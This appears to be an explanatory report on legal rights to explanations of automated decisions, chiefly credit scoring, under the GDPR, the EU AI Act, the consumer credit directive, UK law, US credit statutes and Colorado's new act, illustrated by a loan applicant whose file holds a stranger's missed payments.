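In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2024) doubts that automated systems can supply what people want from an explanation, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. In a passage quoted by the website downes.ca, she argues that asking an automated system for reasons treats it as a rational being, which it isn't, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on her.

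But the applicant can put her question to the bank. People there chose to buy the score and set the threshold, and they can say why they consider missed payments relevant. Taylor's objection is stronger when even they can't tell which pattern in the data produced the score. Vredenburgh's answer then depends on the stakes, and the right doesn't apply if they are low. If they are high and the decision distributes harms or entitlements, an organisation may not use a procedure so opaque that people have no chance to understand how to meet its rules. For other valuable benefits, a more abstract explanation can be enough. She treats credit as an entitlement, so a bank might have to give up an accurate model. That could hurt some borrowers because, as she accepts, complex models can help to distribute benefits fairly.

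For simple decisions, a full explanation would be pointless. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light. A short description of what happened is enough in that case.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a right to an explanation of automated decisions is in most cases superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to get what people want from it. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of similar policies based on social science. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch a wrong decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

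The mixed-up file may not be one of those cases, because a copy of the file might be enough to reveal the error. That would support Karlan and Kugelberg's case against a right to an *explanation*, though the applicant would still need a right to see the file. Their claim about rarity is harder to accept, because nobody can reliably count mistakes of this kind while the people who would recognise them can't see their files.

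### Would she understand it?

Huang and Grote also report an objection from Grote and Paulo (2025) that lay people can't be expected to have both the statistical literacy and the knowledge of the field needed to interpret an explanation of a model correctly. Vredenburgh acknowledges that a simple explanation of a complex model may mislead people into thinking they understand it.

She proposes that organisations provide free experts and advocates. When Indiana tried automated welfare eligibility, people received denials that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Previously, a caseworker could have told them by phone which document or signature was missing, but now they had no one to call. A good adviser can also help many people at once, because most of what an adviser needs to know is about the institution rather than the individual.

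How much help someone needs to challenge a decision depends on the error. The applicant can see without statistics that the missed payments aren't hers. But she would need an expert and other people's data to argue that the model underrates people who have recently changed jobs, and an explanation of her own score would hardly help.

### Gaming and leaks

An organisation that reveals how its model works may also help people to cheat the model. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, explains why this matters more for predictions than for rankings. A hotel that learns that guests rate cleanliness will clean its rooms, which is what the guests wanted. But a borrower who learns that a lender counts credit card use against her may get rid of her cards without becoming more likely to repay. Card use was only a sign of whether she would repay, and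 it stops being a good sign once people change it on purpose.

Lenders could use only features that are hard to manipulate, or retrain their models as people adapt. De Laat considered retraining mainly a promise for the future. Vredenburgh would tell people what causes repayment, so that those who follow the advice become better borrowers. Lazar would explain the system to the community's representatives, who have no loan application to improve. The risk of gaming doesn't justify hiding the applicant's file from her, because she can't game the system by pointing out that a debt isn't hers.

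Publishing the data behind a model could also expose the other people in it, and companies could sell or reuse the data for other purposes. De Laat also worries that publishing a model that used race or religion might deepen prejudice against the group concerned. Companies add that they need to keep their models from competitors. De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should have full access, bound to secrecy where necessary. Individuals should still be able to inspect their own entries and get an explanation of decisions about them.

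### Who should come first?

The emphasis on oversight has grown since then. Söderlund's doctoral thesis at Lund University, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (2025), compares what individuals and authorities can see under three EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. She finds that individuals' rights remain relevant but can't by themselves ensure that AI systems are lawful, ethical and robust. The laws give national and EU authorities far more access, which puts those authorities in the best position to ensure this.

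Discrimination shows why their access matters. US regulators use a rule of thumb under which a hiring procedure looks suspect if it selects a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 70%. A woman it rejects can't calculate this ratio because she sees only her own rejection letter.

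An authority that has access may not use it. Söderlund warns that much depends on whether authorities are independent of political and industry pressure, take enforcement seriously and have enough resources. Defenders of individual rights can add that authorities often act only after somebody complains, so affected people need to know enough to complain. Behm's case reached the federal agency because a friend happened to mention Behm's score and his father knew what to do about it.

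### Dividing the work

Under Huang and Grote's division of labour, experts establish that a system is reliable by documenting, validating and auditing it, and by monitoring it in use. The public is entitled to assurance that competent people have done this work properly, much as people rely on scientists without rerunning their experiments. Affected people test their own cases, with an adviser's help if they need it.

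The experts' checks can't replace the individual's, because reliability is measured across all of a model's decisions. Suppose that 20 of the agency's 10,000 files contain another person's debts and that each error leads to a wrong refusal. These errors lower the accuracy of the bank's decisions by only 0.2 percentage points. An auditor who drew 500 files at random would pick one of the 20 on average, and she probably wouldn't notice the error. Likewise, an applicant who finds that her own file is correct doesn't learn whether the model treats women fairly.

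The arrangement works better if what individuals find reaches the experts. Vredenburgh suggests that free advisers could gather what their clients find and notice patterns that no single client could see. If the 20 people took their refusals to the same adviser, she might notice that they all had common names and ask the authority to look at how the agency matches its files.

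## When does the law treat a decision as automated?

Under several laws, a loan refusal counts as a human decision only if the loan officer really considered the file. If the officer just signed the system's output, the refusal counts as automated, and the applicant gains the right to have a person review the case and to contest the result. The applicant can't tell which happened, because the refusal letter is the same either way.

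A French law of January 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the principle to other decisions, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, kept it as Article 22.

### Article 22 step by step

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, splits Article 22 into three conditions, all of which must hold. There must be a decision. It must be "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way.

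The condition about effects is usually met in cases like the applicant's. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an agency refuses a social benefit. The GDPR's introductory notes give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Most targeted advertising does not affect people this significantly.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This stops the bank from avoiding Article 22 by having just anyone approve the system's output, which a literal reading of "solely" would allow. An officer who signs a refusal after seeing only a score of 0.76 and a recommendation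 to refuse probably doesn't meet the standard. Neither does an officer who reads the file carefully but isn't allowed by the bank to approve anything below 0.80.

A decision that meets all three conditions is lawful only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards. Sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, can be used in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

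Article 22 describes a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which sounds like something a person has to claim. The authorities read it as a prohibition instead, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, agreed in 2023, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's note on the judgment, explains. The bank therefore needs an exception even if no applicant ever complains. (Article 22 also lay behind a fine of €825 million for Uber.)

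### Did the agency decide, or the bank?

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it decides nothing because it only sends the bank a score. It took this position when a woman whom a lender had turned down asked how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret.

The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. They were considering a lender that refused people with low scores "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* identifies that phrase as central to the result.

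The court's main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could decline to explain its method because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain it because it had received only a number. The missed payments on the applicant's record came from the agency's matching software, which the bank has never examined. After SCHUFA, she may also have rights against the agency, which is better placed to find the fault.

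Whether a score counts as an automated decision depends on how strongly the bank relies on it. Suppose 1,000 people scored below 0.80 last year. If the bank's officers refused 990 of them, the score was the decision, but if they refused 600, it probably wasn't. The judgment sets no threshold that would settle a case in between, such as 850 refusals. The agency that produces the scores may not know how many people were refused, since that depends on the bank's officers. If it sells identical scores to two banks, it could be making automated decisions about one bank's applicants and not about the other's.

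Counting refusals also does not by itself show whether a human was meaningfully involved. As with VioGén, the Spanish police tool, a high rate of agreement may only mean that the score is usually right. The phrase "draws strongly" seems to require reliance on the score, not merely agreement with it, but reliance is much harder to measure than the proportion of refusals.

If an agency's score counts as a decision, the agency needs an exception. It is hard to argue that a contract makes automation *necessary* when the bank employs loan officers who could decide instead. Michalsons, another law firm, notes that the judges sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

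### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use. The change would let organisations rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Commission also proposed replacing the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a statement that organisations may take one where an exception applies. Both changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, the reform package that also produced the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties, but EU legislators have handled the delay separately and these changes aren't law.

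The member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, had doubts about the proposal. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, reported that an early compromise appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, went back to wording Article 22 as a right. That matters because the SCHUFA judgment interpreted the old wording as a prohibition. But the draft brought back the proposal's clarification that a decision may be automated even if a human could make it. It adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive.

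The governments announced an agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. That may take a while, since *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed on data protection and online privacy alone. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

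Neither the Commission's text nor the June draft would change the meaning of "solely". Banks could refuse loans without human involvement in more cases, but the applicants they refused would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result. Some banks might become more candid, since a bank that can lawfully automate its refusals has less reason to pretend that an officer makes them.

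### The UK's version

The UK has already loosened its rule. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Organisations no longer need an exception to make a significant decision by solely automated means, provided they supply safeguards, though Article 22B keeps tighter limits on using sensitive data. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

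Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the affected person can receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association, that these safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where the AI materially influenced the result.

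Suppose two women apply to a British bank for loans, and each has a stranger's missed payments in her file. A program refuses the first at once. An officer spends twenty minutes on the second woman's file, finds nothing odd, and defers to the score. Under Article 22C, only the first applicant has the four safeguards, although the same error led to both refusals. The second has already had human intervention, so it makes some sense not to offer it again, but the officer's review gave her no information about the decision and no chance to say that the payments weren't hers.

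An organisation usually judges first which kind of decision it is taking, and it can be wrong. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, reports on employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most thought the tools only supported their decisions, mainly because they believed their staff were meaningfully involved. The evidence indicated that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. The tools often produced "fit" scores, which the ICO classes as profiling, so Article 22A's instruction to consider profiling is relevant. The employers may have been honestly mistaken, since someone who sees a recruiter at a desk can easily assume that the recruiter is deciding. But the experiments on biased recommendations show how closely people can follow a machine.

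### What a public official must find out

UK public authorities also have a common law duty that still applies when a human makes the decision. It wouldn't help the loan applicant, because the bank is a private company, but it could help someone who has lost a benefit or been refused housing.

The duty takes its name from Tameside, a district near Manchester. The council had agreed to turn its selective grammar schools into comprehensives, which admit pupils of all abilities. In 1976, a newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan. In the House of Lords, then the highest court, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken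 reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't established whether the council could run a tolerable selection without them.

Later judges interpreted the duty narrowly. In a 2014 case over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides what to look into and how far. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, which lawyers call the *Wednesbury* standard. It isn't enough that further inquiry would have been sensible; the missing information has to be so central that deciding without it was irrational. But the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2019 that the more discretion an authority has, the more important it is that it has the relevant information.

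Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, the official must inquire into the system as well as the case. This includes finding out whether the system's output answers the question the official must decide under the statute (its suitability) and how often it is wrong (its reliability). How much the official must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the system.

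Suppose a council is allowed to stop a benefit if the claimant has moved in with a partner, and it buys a tool that predicts which claims contain an error of any kind. An official sees a high score and stops the payment. She still doesn't know whether the claimant has moved in with a partner, since the predicted error could be a wrong figure for the rent. Now suppose the tool predicts whether a partner has moved in, but 40 of every 100 people it flags live alone. An official who doesn't know this might treat a flag as near proof, when she ought to treat it as a reason to investigate.

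Huq reports that Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, wants a more demanding duty to inquire where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and doubts whether the *Wednesbury* standard is enough. As an alternative, Craig suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because what an authority needs to know to decide rationally depends on the circumstances. If the authority relies heavily on a tool's recommendation, facts about the tool can become central without any change in the standard.

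Huq's approach is easier for a judge to adopt because it only applies the old test to a new kind of fact. It works well against an authority that asked nothing, but may not work against one that asked the vendor whether the tool was accurate, received a brochure and asked nothing more. A court might consider further questions desirable and still find that a reasonable authority could have stopped there. Craig's stricter test would make a difference in that case.

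*AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, similarly advises councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where a tool's key inputs came from or how good they are. In a lecture, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) examined where judicial review is suited to scrutinising AI and automated decisions and where it is "not yet adequately suited".

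### Laws that apply even when a human decides

Some newer laws grant rights that don't depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The EU AI Act grants a right to an explanation when a deployer takes certain decisions "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives borrowers rights when an assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data.

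The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* is the official summary of an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act defines the technology broadly enough to include scores and rankings that merely "guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, but its duties arise only if the technology "materially influence[s]" a decision in one of several listed areas, including lending, employment and housing. According to the National Law Review, that means the tool plays a meaningful role in the decision. The act replaces most of a broader 2024 law, which would have regulated "high-risk" systems much as the EU does.

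Applying these wordings to the same facts shows most clearly how they differ. Suppose the loan officer spends fifteen minutes on the applicant's file and reads the payment records. She has the authority to approve the loan, and last year the bank's officers approved 150 of the 1,000 applicants who scored below 0.80. She considers approving this applicant but refuses, mainly because of the score. The table assumes that each law is in force and governs this bank.

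| Law | Key wording | Would it cover the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the bank | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably not, since the officer weighed the file and could have approved |
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the agency after SCHUFA | the bank "draws strongly" on the score | Unclear, since 85% may not be "almost all cases" |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably not, for the same reason as the bank under the GDPR |
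| EU AI Act | "on the basis of" the output | Probably, since the score was her chief reason |
| EU consumer credit directive | "involves" automated processing | Yes, since a model processed the applicant's data to assess her |
| Colorado's act | "materially influence" | Probably, since the score tipped the decision |

If the officer had signed without reading, the answer in every row would probably be yes. If the applicant had scored 0.85 and the officer had refused her for requesting a larger loan than the bank ever makes, there would be a good case only for applying the directive, and only if the bank had used the score in its assessment.

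With a low threshold, lenders may have to explain scores that made no difference. The directive limits this burden by covering only credit, and the AI Act and Colorado's act limit it by listing the kinds of decision they cover. Lawyers can also dispute the middle wordings. A bank might argue that "on the basis of" means "mainly on the basis of", or that the score had no influence because its officer would have refused credit anyway.

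Such arguments are hard for an applicant to answer. To show that the assessment involved automated processing, she only needs to establish that the bank used a model to assess her. But to show that the score materially influenced the refusal, or that the officer's review was token, she needs information that only the bank could have recorded: what the officer looked at, how long the review took and what the officer would have done without the score.

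## What must affected people be told?

The bank and the credit agency hold nearly all the evidence the applicant would need, and several laws require them to share some of it with her. In the EU she usually has to ask for an explanation, while in the United States a lender that refuses her generally has to offer reasons without being asked.

### A phone contract at €10 a month

The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK. The operator said her credit standing was insufficient, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, notes that her score was in fact good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

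Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation has made a solely automated decision about them, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), CK wanted this information so that she could understand the basis of the calculation and correct it if necessary. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the agency had broken the GDPR, at least by failing to explain properly why it couldn't give her the information.

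CK still didn't get an adequate explanation. The city authorities in Vienna declined her request to enforce the decision, so she went to court again. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to do in practice.

The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used and how. One suitable way is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Sending her the algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

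The loan application shows why. Suppose the agency's model calculates the probability of repayment as 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is a weighted sum of the applicant's features and each missed payment lowers *z* by 0.25. Everything else in her file brings *z* to 1.66, and the two missed payments reduce it to 1.16, so her score is 0.76 instead of 0.84. Few borrowers could work this out from the formula, and even a statistician couldn't tell from it what the agency had entered for her. A plain sentence saying that the agency had entered two missed payments would help her more.

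The judgment requires an explanation that makes the use of the applicant's data understandable, but it doesn't always have to be a counterfactual one. The right to an explanation also depends on the decision being automated. If the bank's officers often depart from the score, the agency may not have made a decision under the SCHUFA judgment, and could refuse to explain its logic. The applicant would still be entitled to a copy of her data, which should include the missed payments.

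Another limit is that an explanation of the score can't fully explain why the operator turned CK down, because CK's score was good. The operator would have to say what it did with the assessment, but the dispute that reached the CJEU was with the agency.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Austrian law had given the agency a stronger reason to disclose little. The provision, which the datenschutz notizen blog identifies as Section 4(6) of the country's data protection act, generally denied people a right of access where access would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion.

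A company can still object to a disclosure if it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, but it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the affected person may see, since that person has no automatic right to the whole method. The company therefore can't make this decision itself by declaring its method secret, as SCHUFA did with its weightings.

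The agency might have a reasonable claim to keep its weights from competitors who could pose as borrowers. It would have a much weaker claim to withhold the fact that it recorded two missed payments against the applicant, so secrecy should seldom prevent her from finding the mix-up. Another applicant, who suspects that the model underrates people who have recently changed jobs, would have more difficulty because she may need the weights themselves. She would have to trust the authority to assess material that she can't see or comment on, and to do so while the loan still matters to her.

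### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. The text appears on the European Commission's information site, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. An affected person can use it when all of the following hold:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure are the one exception.
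- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She doesn't have to prove that it does.

The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision ..." and of the main elements of the decision. For the loan, the bank would have to explain its officer's part as well as the score. It might say, for example, that she saw a score of 0.76 and a recommendation to refuse, and followed the recommendation without looking at the payment records. The GDPR's right concerns the logic of the automated processing, so an explanation given under it might never include what the officer did.

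The Article 86 right to an explanation doesn't apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes an exception. It also doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right. Borrowers may therefore get explanations under other laws, and Article 86 could matter more to people refused a job or a benefit after a human review.

The Act's introductory notes describe decisions based *mainly* on the system's output, which a bank could cite to argue for a narrow reading of Article 86. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that the article covers any use of a system that by its nature can substantially influence the result. They reason that the SCHUFA judgment had already extended the GDPR to scores on which lenders rely heavily, so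 a narrow Article 86 would add almost nothing, and legislators presumably meant it to add something.

A system on the Annex III list doesn't count as high-risk if, among other things, it doesn't materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 doesn't apply where this exemption already covers the system the provider supplies. But they argue that a bank that buys a high-risk system can't avoid explaining a refusal by insisting that it used the system only in a minor way.

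### Does Article 86 have any effect yet?

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave consumers that date before this year's amendment. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the consolidated text of 27 July marks no change to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also lists 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable.

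In practice, the Article 86 right probably does not apply to any system yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part. An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists the uses, so it is already clear which systems the right covers.

She would have more trouble with the transitional rule for older systems. As worded in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), it exempts the operators of these systems, including deployers, from the whole Act except its bans until the systems' design changes significantly. Every credit-scoring system in use today counts as older, because the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027. Read literally, the rule means no bank has to answer an Article 86 request now, and a bank that keeps its present model may not have to in 2028 either.

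A court might read the rule less literally. The amendment's introductory notes discuss the grace period mainly as a way to sell more units of a product without new certification, and writing a letter to a borrower requires no certification. But the same notes say that existing systems may stay in use without "any additional obligations", so an applicant who relied on Article 86 today would take a considerable risk.

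The postponement also delays Article 26(11), which will require deployers to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system. Without that notice, people often have no way to learn that there is something to ask about. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the amendment, suggest a remedy for people who suspect that a company used AI but can't prove it. If there are objective signs, such as widespread use of these systems in the industry, the company should have to give some account of how it reached its decision. They would keep this duty modest because it is hard for a company to prove that it didn't use AI.

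Enforcement is uneven too. A deployer that fails to tell people about a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act sets no such fine for refusing an explanation under Article 86, so each member state has to create an effective penalty. Cheaper remedies can also be unavailable. In Austria, consumer conciliation is free or inexpensive, but it generally requires a contract, and a person whom a company has refused usually has none. Wendehorst and Dorffner recommend opening conciliation to such people, at least in disputes about AI.

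### Borrowers' rights under the consumer credit directive

Borrowers don't have to wait for the AI Act, because the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive required member states to apply new national rules from 20 November 2026. A directive works through national law, so the applicant would rely on her own country's version and could have to wait if it is passed late.

Because a model processed her data, Article 18 of the directive applies even if an officer carefully considered the file. She can ask the bank for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own point of view and ask the bank to review the assessment and the refusal.

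When the bank turns her down, it must also tell her without undue delay, even if she doesn't ask, that it has done so, that it used automated processing and that she has a right to a human assessment. Under Article 19, if it refused her because of what it found in a credit database, it must also give her the result of the search, the details of the database and the categories of data it took into account. That would give her the name of the agency, which she might not otherwise know.

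The directive also restricts the assessment itself. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and must verify it appropriately. They may not use sensitive data, such as health records, or information from social networks. The applicant could therefore argue that the bank broke the rules by relying on somebody else's missed payments, although the bank could answer that checking a reputable agency's file was appropriate verification. The directive doesn't cover mortgages. Austria, for example, has a separate law for those, which doesn't mention social networks.

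### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. The refusal triggers this duty, whether or not a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

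Under Regulation B, a lender that rejects a credit applicant must name the factors that counted against her, not just tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary suggests that naming more than four factors is unlikely to help. If a points-based model produced the score, one accepted method is to pick the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that she moved too recently.

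A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a report from a credit agency. The lender must then name the agency and disclose any credit score it relied on and the main factors that lowered the score. It must also tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her report and that she can dispute mistakes in it. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

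In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, told lenders that the complexity of an algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons for denying credit. A regulator can withdraw guidance like this fairly easily, but the duty would remain because it comes from statutes, although a weaker regulator might enforce it less. Applicants can also sue lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Most courts don't let applicants sue over a missing notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but applicants can sue a credit reporting agency that fails to investigate a dispute properly.

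### Colorado's replacement law

From January 2027, Colorado will extend rights of this kind beyond credit under SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026. Organisations that use technology covered by the act must tell people that they use it. After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the part the technology played. The person affected can have incorrect personal data corrected, and can ask for a human review where that is "commercially reasonable".

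That last condition could matter a good deal. Colorado's 2024 act would have required human review where it was *technically feasible*. It nearly always is, because a bank can give the file to another officer. Under the new wording, the bank might argue that reviewing a refusal of a $500 loan costs more than the loan would earn.

SB 26-189 makes larger changes to what organisations must do before anybody complains. It drops the duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination that the 2024 act would have imposed, along with the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. This leaves more of the work of finding faults to the people who receive the explanations. They can't sue under SB 26-189, just as they couldn't have under the 2024 act, so a person who gets a useless explanation depends on the state's attorney general to act.

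### The rules side by side

| Law | Trigger | Who explains | Content | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A request about a solely automated decision | The organisation that made it, possibly the credit agency | Which personal data it used, and how | One month, extendable by two | Data protection authorities and courts; fines and compensation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A request about a decision based on a high-risk system's output | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Market surveillance authorities; penalties vary by country |
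| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | A request after a credit assessment involving automated processing | The lender | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect | None fixed for the explanation; notice of refusal without undue delay | National authorities; penalties vary by country |
| US credit statutes | Any refusal of credit; extra duties if the lender used a credit report | The lender | Principal reasons; the agency, score and main factors | Usually 30 days from a completed application | Regulators; some private lawsuits |
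| Colorado SB 26-189 | An adverse decision that the technology materially influenced | The deployer | The decision and the technology's role | 30 days | State attorney general only |

### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose the bank is American. Its adverse-action notice might read:

> We have refused your loan application. Our main reasons were missed payments and the level of your existing debts. We used a credit score of 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the agency named below. The factors that lowered it most were missed payments, existing debts and time in your current job. The agency did not make this decision and cannot tell you our reasons for it. You have 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy of your report, and you can dispute any inaccurate or incomplete information in it. Federal law prohibits us from discriminating against you on grounds such as race, sex or age.

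Now suppose that she lives in the EU, and that the bank relies so heavily on the score that the agency has made an automated decision. If she asks the agency for an explanation, it might write:

> We calculated your score from your income, existing debts, years in your current job and missed payments. Another lender reported to us that you missed two payments, in March and April. Our model compares these facts with the records of past borrowers and estimates how likely you are to repay. Your score was 0.76. The missed payments lowered it most, and without them it would have been 0.84. You can ask us to correct any data that is wrong.

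The American letter comes sooner, and she doesn't have to request it. Its first reason should surprise her, since she has never missed a payment, and she has to get the report to find out which payments the bank means. The European letter gives the dates and shows how much the payments mattered, but she gets it only if she knows that the agency exists and asks it.

Neither letter includes the bank's threshold of 0.80. American law doesn't require the bank to reveal it, and the agency may not know it. The European applicant therefore can't tell that 0.84 would have been enough unless the bank also answers her, for example under the consumer credit directive.

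### Too little information, or too much regulation?

Consumer groups judge an explanation by whether people can act on it. BEUC (2026), the umbrella organisation for Europe's consumer associations, campaigned for a right to an explanation in the AI Act and argues that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Sozialministerium similarly says in its manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

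The two sides also disagreed about this year's amendment to the AI Act. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that BEUC criticised the May political deal for weakening key protections, while the technology industry associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity to simplify the rules further. The industry associations objected to the overall burden of regulation rather than to explanations in particular. Polis had raised a similar concern when he signed Colorado's 2024 act and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect.

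Businesses have good reason not to publish a formula that rivals could copy, and the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets largely addresses this concern. The cost of writing to individuals is a weaker objection. For about fifty years, American lenders have had to be ready to give specific reasons for refusing credit, including refusals based on computer-generated scores, and lending based on scores has flourished there. Their notices can be brief because the law lets them give a reason such as "missed payments" without further detail. Adding the dates and the name of the lender that reported the missed payments would take more work, but the credit agency must already hold those details to investigate disputes.

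## What information can show that a decision was wrong?

The agency's letter in the EU example helps the applicant because it mentions the missed payments. If the agency had instead written, just as truthfully, that a higher income would have lifted her score above 0.80, she would have had nothing to object to.

Both statements are counterfactual explanations. Such explanations can give people advice for next time, known as recourse, or help them challenge the decision already made. Huang and Grote argue that one explanation will rarely do both. Advice has to concern things people can change, such as their income. Explanations that help with a challenge tend to concern things that people can't easily change and that shouldn't have counted, such as race or age. A stranger's missed payments also belong in this second group, because the applicant can't catch up on payments she never owed.

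### Searching for the smallest change

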